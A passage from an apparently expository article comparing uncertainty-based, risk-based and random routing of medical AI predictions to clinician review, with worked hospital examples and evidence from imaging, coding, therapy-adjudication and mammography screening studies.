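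The formula can also favour risk routing, depending partly on what happens to patients whom nobody reviews. If patients receive treatment only with a clinician's approval, those left to the model go untreated whatever their predicted risk, and each patient's expected loss without review is p × c_FN. This loss keeps rising up to the highest risks, so with a perfect expert the best rule is to review the patients at highest risk. In the invented hospital, risk routing would find 36 of the 120 ill patients with its 40 reviews, and uncertainty routing would find 20. Some medical models work roughly this way. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a positive result sends a cell sample to an expert or for a tissue test.

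### How review changes the AUROC

Errors and costs add up patient by patient, so the gain from reviewing one patient doesn't depend on the others. But the AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so how much a review improves it does depend on the other patients. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, point out that research on abstention has mostly used losses defined for each prediction separately. The exchange proof relies on such a loss, so it doesn't show which reviews improve the AUROC most.

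To calculate an AUROC for the whole system, the hospital has to turn the expert's verdict into a score. The simplest way is to overwrite the predicted risk with 1 if the expert finds the condition and 0 if not. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) use an equivalent measure in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. At every possible threshold, they replace the model's answers on the reviewed cases with the correct ones, and they calculate the AUROC from the results.

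The table compares four ways of selecting 40 patients in the invented hospital, all with a perfect expert.

| Patients reviewed | Errors removed, equal costs | Cost saved, missed case counts nine times | AUROC after overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.880 |
| Uncertainty routing (at 0.50) | 20 | 20 | 0.894 |
| Risk routing (at 0.90) | 4 | 4 | 0.883 |
| Random draw | 3.5 | 12.8 | 0.889 |
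| Patients at 0.20 | 8 | 32 | 0.897 |

Uncertainty routing removes the most errors, but reviewing patients at 0.20 gives the highest AUROC. Risk routing removes slightly more errors than random selection but improves the AUROC less.

The reason is the number of pairs that each review can correct. A correct review of an ill patient puts that patient above every healthy one who used to have a higher or equal score, and a correct review of a healthy patient does the reverse. If R is the number of healthy patients with a higher score plus half of those with the same score, and Q is the number of ill patients with a lower score plus half of those with the same score, then a review corrects on average

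p × R + (1 − p) × Q

pairs. This is 50 pairs for a patient at 0.20, 44 at 0.50, about 18 at 0.02 and 12 at 0.90. (Pairs in which the hospital reviews both patients count twice, so the total for 40 reviews is slightly lower than 40 times these numbers.) An ill patient at 0.90 already has a higher score than 876 of the 880 healthy patients, so there is little left to correct. Even reviewing 40 of the patients at 0.02 would raise the AUROC to 0.886, more than risk routing does.

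The most useful patients to review for the AUROC are therefore somewhere in the middle of the ranking, and exactly where depends on the other patients. Their position may or may not coincide with the decision threshold. Patients at 0.20 are the best to review both for the AUROC and for cost at a threshold of 0.1. If the hospital valued errors differently, the best patients to review for cost would change, but the AUROC would stay the same.

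Kivlichan and colleagues found a similar disagreement between measures when studying toxic online comments. They trained language models on Wikipedia discussions, where about 10% of comments were toxic, and also tested them on comments from news sites, where about 2.5% were. The models sent between 0.1% and 20% of comments to a simulated moderator who was always right. Uncertainty routing gave an AUROC about 0.01 higher than sending the comments with the highest toxicity scores, the equivalent of risk routing.

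Their other measure, review efficiency, is the share of reviewed comments on which the model was wrong. It determines how much review improves accuracy:

accuracy after review = model's accuracy + review share × review efficiency

In the invented hospital, review efficiency is 50% for uncertainty routing and 10% for risk routing, so 40 reviews raise accuracy from 91.2% to 93.2% with uncertainty routing and to 91.6% with risk routing. In the comment data, uncertainty routing was more efficient when a small share of comments was reviewed, but the highest-score rule was more efficient when the share was large. This crossover came at a smaller share on the news comments. Even where the highest-score rule was more efficient, AUROC was higher with uncertainty routing. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute the crossover to the models' many false alarms. With calibrated scores and a cut-off of 0.5,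 the exchange proof rules out a crossover, so the scores were probably too high for many harmless comments.

The choice of measure can also change which uncertainty method appears best. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that averages the risk of undetected errors over all possible review shares, and using it substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. For a hospital with a fixed budget, this average is less useful than the result at its own review share, because the best method can vary with the share. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral*, one method was best when people reviewed 5% to 10% of cases, Chow's rule was best at 15% to 20%, and a third method was best at 30% to 50%.

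### Overwriting and averaging

Overwriting replaces a patient's predicted risk with the clinician's verdict, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Averaging combines the two, for example by taking their mean, which moves a patient at 0.50 to 0.75 after a yes and to 0.25 after a no.

When the expert is perfect, averaging their verdict with the model's score loses information. The AUROC in the invented hospital is 0.883 for uncertainty routing, 0.887 for a random draw, 0.881 for risk routing and 0.893 for reviewing patients at 0.20. Uncertainty routing now does worse than a random draw, although the reviewed patients and the expert's verdicts are the same as before. Averaging moves a healthy patient from 0.50 to 0.25, which is still above the ill patients at 0.20, whereas overwriting would have put that patient at the bottom.

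If the clinician errs in 10% of cases, uncertainty routing with overwriting would still remove a net 16 errors, but the AUROC would fall from 0.880 to 0.876. The clinician wrongly clears about 2 of the 20 ill patients under review, and overwriting gives them a score of 0, below almost every healthy patient. This loses about 850 correctly ordered pairs for each of them. Averaging limits this loss and gives an AUROC of 0.883.

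Overwriting and averaging are extremes, since the right weight for a verdict depends on how reliable the clinician is. Bayes' rule gives that weight if the clinician's error rate is known and the clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. For a clinician who errs on 10% of ill and 10% of healthy patients, it raises a predicted risk of 0.50 to 0.90 after a yes and lowers it to 0.10 after a no. The AUROC is then 0.886, higher than with overwriting or averaging.

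Averaging also affects decisions. At a cut-off of 0.5 it never changes the clinician's answer, because the average always falls on the same side of 0.5 as that answer. At a cut-off of 0.1, a clinician's "no" lowers a score of 0.50 only to 0.25, which still counts as positive. Even a perfect expert could not clear any of the healthy patients at 0.50, and uncertainty routing would save nothing instead of 20. A hospital that averages scores would have to check that clinicians can still overrule the model at the cut-off it uses.

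Raghu and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging yes-or-no votes and taking the majority. In their main analysis, if doctors reviewed an image, only the doctors' votes counted. In a second analysis they added the model's vote, and combining doctors and model still did better than either alone. They note that a hospital might prefer to hide the model's answer on uncertain cases so that it doesn't bias the doctors.

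### Why the AUROC on retained patients can mislead

In the ten-patient example, the AUROC on retained patients changed only because the mix of patients did. In the hospital with 1,000 patients, it starts at 0.880. It falls to 0.870 after uncertainty routing removes 40 patients and to 0.833 after risk routing. It stays at 0.880 on average after a random draw and rises to 0.886 if the hospital removes patients at 0.20. Uncertainty routing lowers the AUROC even though it also lowers the error rate among retained patients, from 8.8% to 7.1%.

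A change in how common the condition is cannot alone explain this. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two groups with the same 100 ill patients, one with 100 healthy patients and one with 1,900. The AUROC is 0.934 in both because the healthy patients' scores have the same distribution in each. The AUROC depends on which ill and healthy patients leave.

In medical data, routing does change how common a condition is among the reviewed and the remaining patients. In the chest X-ray study in *CRC-Router*, findings were 1.5 to 7 times as common among escalated cases as in the whole population, for the ten diseases with meaningful escalation rates. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a model on 25 clinical conditions and removed the least confident predictions. The AUROC on the rest often stagnated or got worse, and it fell sharply at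 extreme cut-offs, where nearly all the remaining patients belonged to one class. The study links smaller improvements to poor calibration among patients with the condition. Poor calibration can't be the whole explanation, because the invented model is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC on retained patients still falls under uncertainty routing.

Pugnana and Ruggieri measured the effect on nine data sets, none of them medical. On a credit data set with 6.7% positive cases, abstaining on the predictions nearest 0.5 lowered the AUROC on retained cases from 0.861 at a target coverage of 99% to 0.738 at 75%. They attribute such drops to unbalanced data, but imbalance doesn't fully explain them. On another credit data set, with 22% positives, the AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.695, while on a data set with 25% positives it rose from 0.928 to 0.958.

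Pugnana and Ruggieri then designed a rule to choose the band of scores whose removal most improves the AUROC on the retained cases. On the first credit data set, it raised the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.904 over the same range of coverage. Their formulas for the edges of the band use the current AUROC and the proportion of negative cases instead of distance from 0.5. For the 1,000 invented patients, both edges fall among the patients at 0.20. However, their rule gave lower accuracy on the retained cases than abstaining near 0.5.

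## What happens when the routing rules are tested against random review?

No rule based on predicted risk alone removes more errors than uncertainty routing if predicted risks are calibrated, all errors are equally serious and clinicians are equally likely to err on every patient. Hospitals rarely meet all of these conditions, so researchers have to test the rules on patients with known diagnoses. No published study appears to have compared uncertainty, risk and random routing on the same patients with the same share sent for review. Most comparisons test one or two measures of uncertainty against random selection. The closest to a three-way test is in hospital coding, where researchers compared selection by confidence, by financial impact and at random.

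### Random and oracle baselines

Random review removes right and wrong predictions in proportion, so on average the model's accuracy on the remaining patients equals its overall accuracy, whatever share is reviewed. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this baseline to test a model that classifies small patches of bowel tissue and states its confidence. The patches with the lowest confidence go to a simulated specialist, and the score is the model's accuracy on the rest, averaged over review shares. A score above the model's overall accuracy means that the stated confidence contains some information about errors. According to the study, many patches come from the same slide, so treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

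An oracle uses the correct answers to select the cases that the model got wrong. No hospital could do this, but it shows the most that any rule could achieve, which depends on the model's error rate and the share of patients reviewed. An oracle that selects 20% of patients for review catches every error if the model is wrong for 13% of patients, but only half of the errors if it is wrong for 40%.

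The two baselines together give a simple measure of a routing rule:

share of possible gain = (errors caught by the rule − errors caught at random) / (errors caught by the oracle − errors caught at random)

This is 0 for a rule that does no better than a random draw and 1 for a perfect rule. It allows a rough comparison of studies that use different models and scores.

### Where uncertainty does better than a random draw

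Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, ran an early large test on retinal photographs. They trained a network on 35,126 images to detect diabetic eye disease and tested it on another 53,576. About 73% of the images showed no disease. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the network's predictions under Monte Carlo dropout.

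When Leibig and colleagues set aside the most uncertain 20% of images, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they set aside a random 20%. The difference is larger when measured in errors caught. The network is wrong on roughly 13 of every 100 images, and a random 20 contain 2.6 of those errors on average. Uncertainty routing leaves at most 8 errors among the other 80 images, so it catches at least 5, nearly twice as many for the same number of reviews.

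With uncertainty routing at 90% accuracy on the retained images, the network had already classified about 15 of the 20 reviewed images correctly, and 8 of the 13 errors remained. Perfect routing could have caught all 13, so uncertainty routing achieved a little under a quarter of the possible gain over random review.

The AUROC on the retained images rose from 0.889 with no referral to 0.898, 0.908 and 0.918 when the most uncertain 10%, 20% and 30% were set aside. On a separate collection of 1,200 images, it rose from 0.936 to 0.968 when the most uncertain 30% were set aside. Setting aside images at random would leave these figures unchanged on average. Part of the increase could come from a change in the mix of patients, but sensitivity and specificity improved too. Referring between 0% and 20% of images, depending on the network and the data, was enough to exceed the British screening programme's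 minimum standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

Leibig and colleagues also tried routing by the network's ordinary probability, with dropout switched off, and got no consistent improvement. This seems to conflict with the chest X-ray study by Hauke and colleagues, in which the margin alone provided most of the ability to detect errors, but the two studies used different scores. Hauke and colleagues measured how well the margin separated wrong predictions from right ones, whereas Leibig and colleagues used the AUROC on retained images for this comparison. Removing patients with risks near 0.5 can lower that AUROC even when it removes many errors, as it did in the invented hospital. Dropout's advantage in the retinal study may therefore be partly due to the score used.

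Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, found a much larger difference between choosing scans by confidence and choosing them at random, but part of it came from reviewing scans where the network outlined nothing, which needs no measure of uncertainty. They trained three networks to outline liver tumours on CT scans from 103 patients and tested them on 118 scans from other institutions. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which measures its overlap with an expert's outline from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). A network's confidence was its average predicted probability inside its own outline. If it outlined nothing, its confidence was set to zero, so those scans were reviewed first.

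The table gives the average Dice coefficient on the retained scans for the network that did best on these 118 scans.

| Share of scans sent | Random draw (expected) | Empty outlines first, then random | Lowest confidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The network outlined nothing on 22 of the 118 scans. Until the review share reached about 20%, the confidence rule sent only those scans for review. Above that share, ranking the other scans by confidence added a clear benefit. At 30%, the 35 scans sent for review included 28 of the 34 on which the network's outline missed the tumour completely, compared with about 10 expected in a random 35. Averaged over review shares from 0% to 70%, ranking by confidence achieved about 90% of the possible gain, while sending scans with empty outlines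 first achieved about 36%.

These figures are probably too favourable for ordinary practice. Kutlu and colleagues left out the 13 scans without a tumour, so an empty outline was always wrong. In a clinic where many patients have no liver tumour, an empty outline would often be right, and a rule that sent every empty outline to clinicians first would waste reviews.

The results also depended heavily on the network. One of the three, a transformer, never produced an empty outline. On scans where it failed completely, its highest predicted probability averaged about 0.98, compared with 0.41 to 0.46 for the other two. Sending the least confident half of the scans for review raised its average Dice coefficient only from about 0.22 to 0.39. A hospital could not have detected this problem from the confidence scores alone, because the network was most confident when it outlined the wrong structure.

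Kutlu and colleagues then tested whether a confidence cut-off chosen at one site works at another. They set it to send 30% of scans for review in a separate collection of 15, then applied it unchanged to the 118 scans. It sent 22% of scans for one network, 17% for another and 59% for the transformer. A hospital with a fixed number of reviews would do better to rank its own patients by confidence than to use a cut-off chosen elsewhere.

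### Stated confidence and past corrections

Language models can state their confidence as a number, which gives a hospital an easy way to rank cases for review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* compared this ranking with a rule that learns from the clinician's past corrections. The records came from 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each of 780 changes of treatment, GPT-5-mini decided whether the patient had started a new line of therapy. Before receiving any feedback, it made 56 errors, but roughly three in ten patients had at least one, and a patient counted as correct only if every decision was right.

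The model gave 96% of its decisions a confidence of 8 or more out of 10. The study multiplied each patient's scores into one figure. Since the scores were so similar, that figure depended mostly on how many treatments the patient had received, and patients with long histories went to review first.

The alternative rule groups similar treatment changes, such as adding a drug or repeating the same combination, and tracks how often clinicians overturn the model's decisions in each group. Its estimate of the chance that a decision is wrong is

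p̂ = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently they judge such changes. Suppose the starting estimate is 0.5 and clinicians have overturned 1 of 16 similar decisions. The estimated chance of an error is (1 + 2) / 20 = 0.15. The rule calculates a confidence score for each patient by multiplying together the chances that each decision is right, and the clinician reviews the patients with the lowest scores. Each batch of reviews updates n and e.

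This worked because the model's errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of all changes but 5% of errors. Repeats of one type of two-drug combination made up 2% of changes but 14% of errors, because the record often doesn't show whether the patient was resuming treatment after a pause or had relapsed.

| Rule | Accuracy on unreviewed patients at 14% reviewed | At 28% | At 42% | Share reviewed to leave errors in 5% of the cohort |
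|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.8% | 70.1% | 71.0% | 81.9% |
| Model's stated confidence | 73.2% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| Past corrections | 76.5% | 85.4% | 90.9% | 44.6% |
| Oracle | 79.8% | 93.6% | 100.0% | 29.8% |

With 28 reviews per 100 patients, random selection leaves about 22 patients with an error, selection by stated confidence leaves 16, by past corrections 11 and by the oracle 5. Stated confidence therefore achieves about a third of the possible gain over random selection, and past corrections about two thirds. Accuracy rises slightly even under random selection because, as with every rule in the comparison, the clinician's decisions go back into the model's instructions and change some of its later answers.

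Outside a simulation, a hospital wouldn't know how many errors remained, so it would have to use an estimate to decide when to stop reviewing. When patients were routed by past corrections, the estimated error fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients, when the true error was already down to 2.1%. When they were routed by stated confidence, the estimate reached 5% after 84% had been reviewed. Both rules would therefore need more reviews in practice than the table shows, and the difference between them may also be larger.

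The evidence comes from one small group of 136 patients. Researchers at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb designed the rule and tested it. They repeated the simulation on 100 samples of 100 patients, all drawn from this group, so any two samples had at least 64 patients in common. The narrow confidence interval around the main result, 43.5% to 45.7%, therefore gives little information about how the rule would do with other patients or at other hospitals.

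### When confidence does no better than chance

After a patient leaves hospital, staff assign diagnosis codes to the record, and in many countries these codes determine how much the hospital is paid. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated the review of codes assigned by a model. The simulation routed records, and no treatment decision depended on it, but it compared several rules with the same shares of records reviewed, and its results are a useful counterexample.

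The test data covered 19,827 American hospital admissions and 7,942 possible codes. Chen and colleagues gave each code a financial weight, which is higher for codes that tend to appear in expensive admissions. Their main score is the sum of the weights of all missed and wrongly added codes. They also used F1, which does not use these weights. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of true codes that the model finds, and it equals 1 when the coding is perfect.

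| Rule | Cut in money-weighted error at 10% review | At 20% | At 50% | F1 at 20% review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 20.0% | 50.1% | 0.678 |
| Lowest confidence | 8.0% | 19.7% | 55.6% | 0.679 |
| Highest estimated financial impact | 27.2% | 43.2% | 75.4% | 0.742 |
| Oracle | 30.1% | 47.4% | 79.4% | 0.757 |

Reviewing a random fifth of admissions removes about a fifth of the error, because the simulated reviewer corrects everything in a reviewed record. Selecting the admissions the model was least confident about did no better than random selection when 20% were reviewed, slightly worse at 10%, and better only at 50%. Selecting the 20% with the largest estimated financial impact achieved 85% of the possible gain.

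Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's uncertainty is a poor guide to financial risk. As in the theory of unequal costs, the expected loss from an error is its probability multiplied by its cost, but the model's confidence relates only to the probability. A reviewer who checks the codes the model is least sure about may spend time on cheap admissions and leave expensive admissions unchecked. The same problem could arise in medicine if the model is least sure about patients for whom a mistake would do little harm.

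The mismatch between uncertainty and stakes cannot fully explain the result, though. Selecting by financial impact also gave a much higher F1, which weights cheap and expensive codes equally, while selecting by confidence barely improved it. Selecting by confidence must therefore have missed many of the admissions with the most errors as well as those with the most money at stake.

Record length is one possible reason. Suppose one record has 20 codes, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and another has two codes, each with a 40% chance. The long record has two expected errors and the short one has 0.8, but a score that averages confidence over codes would send the short record for review first. Estimated financial impact adds up over the record, so it favours long records with many possible errors. Multiplying the confidence scores had a similar effect in the line-of-therapy study, and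 even poorly calibrated confidence did better than a random draw in that study.

The money-weighted score is also a less direct measure of revenue than its name implies. Chen and colleagues removed each of 20 codes in turn from the admissions where it was a secondary diagnosis and recalculated the American payment category. Only six of the codes changed the category in any admission. The weight reflects the kind of admission in which a code appears, so a 43.2% cut in the score doesn't mean that the hospital recovers 43.2% of lost income.

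### Risk routing against a random draw

Direct comparisons between risk routing and random selection seem to be rarer than tests of uncertainty routing. *Information rather than architecture* describes one for women referred for colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix. A clinician first assesses every woman. A model that doesn't use the clinician's assessment then ranks the women the clinician judged negative by their predicted risk, and flags the top 10%, 20% or 30% for another review. The test compares the number of missed cases of precancer or cancer among the flagged women with the number expected if as many women were flagged at random.

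Selecting by risk makes sense here because every woman on the list has a negative result, so the only possible error is a missed case. In this situation, the expected-loss formula favours risk routing over uncertainty routing.

Some evidence also supports using predicted risk together with uncertainty. The chest X-ray system in *CRC-Router* learns from several features which findings to escalate. Removing predicted risk lowered the share of findings the system could accept at its target error rate by 6.2%, more than removing any other feature did. This doesn't show that sending the highest-risk patients for review works, since a learned rule can use high risk as a reason either to accept a finding or to escalate it.

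### What a perfect reviewer hides

The line-of-therapy study and the main coding simulation assume a perfect reviewer. *Response-time process signals for selective escalation in reduced-item mental health symptom screening* makes the same assumption, with a full questionnaire in place of a clinician. Everyone answers 19 questions, and between 5% and 30% of participants answer 18 more. The full questionnaire's result replaces the provisional one and is also treated as the correct answer, so escalation can never make a result worse.

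The retinal and liver studies have no reviewer, because they drop the referred cases and score the rest. When error counts are compared at a fixed review share, this is equivalent to assuming that reviewers make no errors, since the rule that leaves the fewest errors among retained patients would then also leave the fewest overall. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) assigns deferred images to a separate pathway for radiologists and counts them as neither diagnosed nor correct. This is a more careful account of what the model achieves, but it still leaves the radiologists' effect unknown.

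Chen and colleagues repeated their simulation with a fallible reviewer, who had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of failing to correct each error. At a 20% review share, the reduction from selecting by financial impact fell from 43.2% to 38.9%, 34.6% and 30.2%. These figures are 43.2% multiplied by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The same multiplication would apply to every other rule, so this kind of test cannot change which rule comes first. The test also leaves out reviewers who replace a correct code with a wrong one, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

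The ranking of the routing rules can change if reviewers find some cases harder than others. In the retinal results, for every 100 images, uncertainty routing leaves about 8 errors among the 80 not sent for review, and a random draw leaves about 10.4. With a perfect reviewer, uncertainty routing would therefore always look better by 2.4 errors. Suppose instead that a doctor would err on 10% of randomly chosen images. Reviewing 20 of them adds 2 errors, for a total of 12.4. If the doctor also errs on 10% of the uncertain images, uncertainty routing leaves 10 errors in total and is better. If the doctor errs on 22% of them, the two rules are equal, and above that rate a random draw is better.

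Reviewers may also behave differently when they know that the model has declined to answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians in a simulated task of diagnosing and treating hospital patients. Withholding some of the model's predictions increased false negatives. A reviewer's error rate measured without AI may therefore underestimate their error rate on the patients a model refers.

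## How do breast-screening studies choose which mammograms radiologists read?

In breast screening, large studies have tested routing using radiologists' real decisions rather than assuming that reviewers are always right. A Swedish trial routed mammograms by predicted risk, and a Dutch study of past mammograms routed them by uncertainty.

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. If a finding is difficult, radiologists discuss it at a consensus meeting, or another reader arbitrates. They then clear the woman or recall her for more tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.

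Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%, so even perfect human reading would have missed the rest.

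Screening studies use both counts to calculate sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

### Risk routing in the Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. It ran at four Swedish sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that a commercial program, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. At least one radiologist read every examination, and a second read those with a score of 10.

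The radiologists also saw the risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them. For the 1% of examinations at highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only about 39% of these women.

The table shows the results by risk score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. It leaves out 306 whose examinations the program failed to score.

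| Risk score | Women | Readers | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 416 | 208 | 72.3 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 181 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the detected cancers. The score may have influenced this figure by making radiologists look harder at some mammograms than at others. However, in a retrospective Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to a similar share of the cancers found at screening (87%), but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would have had their mammograms read by only one radiologist.

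Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The recall rate was 2.1% with AI and 1.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group had 772 false alarms and the control group 765. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248) than in the control group (109,692).

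Choosing who gets a second reader probably doesn't explain the extra cancers. No woman in the AI group had more readers than she would have had under double reading, so routing alone could at best have matched double reading's detection rate. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If that figure applies here, routing could have preserved at most that benefit, while the increase in the trial was 1.4 per 1,000. The risk scores and the marks are a more likely cause. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to make radiologists more alert on high-risk examinations and less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk ones.

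*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, after two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It did so narrowly, with an upper limit of 18%, but did not establish a decrease. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 20 mm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

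Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, making the sensitivities 338 / (338 + 82) and 262 / (262 + 93). Most of the difference comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light more than two years after screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Of the 76, 23 were in situ (they had not spread into the surrounding tissue). Later screening rounds should show how much the women gained from earlier detection.

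### Uncertainty routing in Dutch records

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center used past examinations to test a different design, in which a model decides the cases it is certain about and two radiologists read the rest. Their study appeared in *Radiology* in August 2025, and the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, summarised it in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The data covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Two radiologists had already read every examination, so Verboom and colleagues could use those decisions for the cases in which the model was uncertain.

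The model finds suspicious regions in a mammogram, estimates how likely each is to be malignant and combines these estimates into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a trade-press account of the study, Verboom and colleagues tried eight measures of uncertainty. Some used the spread of predictions under Monte Carlo dropout, and others used the probability output. They calculated the measures either from the most suspicious region or from all regions.

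Each version of the rule had one cut-off for uncertainty and another for the malignancy score. If the uncertainty was above its cut-off, two radiologists read the examination. Otherwise, the model recalled the woman if her malignancy score was above its cut-off and cleared her if it was not. Verboom and colleagues used half of the women to find the cut-offs that sent the smallest share of examinations to radiologists while keeping detection at least as high as under double reading, and recall no higher. They then tested the rule on the other half.

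Three of the eight measures allowed the model to take over some examinations without worse results. The best was the entropy of the mean malignancy probability in the most suspicious region. This measure depends only on that mean, so it does not reflect disagreement among repeated predictions. The measures based on the spread of those predictions required more computation and did no better.

With this measure, radiologists read 61.9% of examinations and the model decided 38.1%. Together they found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The model alone would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find about as many cancers as double reading.

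The model's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. Part of that difference could come from the mix of cases in each group, so the comparison with radiologists is better evidence. When the model's specificity matched the radiologists', its sensitivity on certain examinations was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading, a difference that could be due to chance. On uncertain examinations, the model did worse than the radiologists.

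Only one cancer that radiologists had found at screening would have been missed because the model confidently classified the mammogram as normal. It was an in situ cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and one of the two original readers had also judged her mammogram normal.

RSNA gives the entropy as 0.57 for this case, and as 0.86 and 0.98 for two cancers that the rule would have sent to radiologists. The cut-off for uncertainty must therefore lie between 0.57 and 0.86, and 61.9% of examinations were above it. If these values are in bits, they correspond to probabilities of about 0.13, 0.28 and 0.42 in the most suspicious region, so every examination above the cut-off had a region with a probability of at least 0.13. Fewer than 1 in 100 examinations were of women with a known cancer, so the model's probabilities were much too high as estimates of cancer risk. This did not spoil the result, because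 Verboom and colleagues set the cut-offs using real outcomes, but another screening programme would probably have to set its own.

### Why routing by score needed more readings

Verboom and colleagues also tried a form of risk routing on the same data, sending radiologists only the examinations with the highest malignancy scores. Radiologists had to read 91.1% of all examinations to keep detection and recall close to double reading, compared with 61.9% under uncertainty routing. This is close to a direct comparison of the two rules, but it holds detection and recall roughly constant while the share of examinations read varies. A hospital with a fixed budget needs to know how detection and recall differ when both rules send radiologists the same share. The study also did not test random selection.

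Much of the difference may come from which decisions the model could make on the examinations it didn't pass to radiologists. Under uncertainty routing, it made 19% of all recalls, or about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations, and cleared about 377 per 1,000. A confident recall could find a cancer that both radiologists had missed, offsetting one that the model had wrongly cleared. Under risk routing, all the high scores went to radiologists, so the model presumably only cleared women. The system could then never find more cancers than double reading had, and would find fewer if the model cleared a single cancer by mistake.

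The MASAI results show how strict it is to require that a rule keep every cancer radiologists found. In the first analysis of the trial's AI group, 21% of the women had the lowest risk score, and one of the 244 detected cancers was among them, so such a rule could not have left all of these women to the model. If the rule had been allowed to miss six of the 244 cancers, it could have left every woman with a score of 1 to 7 to the model, or 76% of the women.

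According to AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, Verboom and colleagues suggest a variant in which the model alone handles only examinations with a low probability of cancer and high certainty. Radiologists would then also read the 4.5 examinations per 1,000 on which the model would have recalled the woman, raising the share they read from 61.9% to about 62.4%. Because the model would handle only examinations with low predicted risk, this variant is very close to risk routing. It could detect fewer cancers than the original design, however, because radiologists might overrule some of the model's correct recalls.

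### Readings, examinations and time

In MASAI the model decided no examinations alone, yet radiologists made 44% fewer readings. In the Dutch study it decided 38% alone, and the workload fell by 38%. The reason is that a programme with double reading can save one reading or two on each examination:

share of readings saved = share read by the model alone + ½ × share read by one radiologist

In the Dutch design, the first share is 38.1% and the second is zero. In MASAI, the first is zero and the second is about 92%, because some examinations without a score also had two readers. For MASAI, the formula gives a saving of 46%. The measured saving was slightly smaller because the trial also counted readings at consensus meetings, which were about equally common in both groups.

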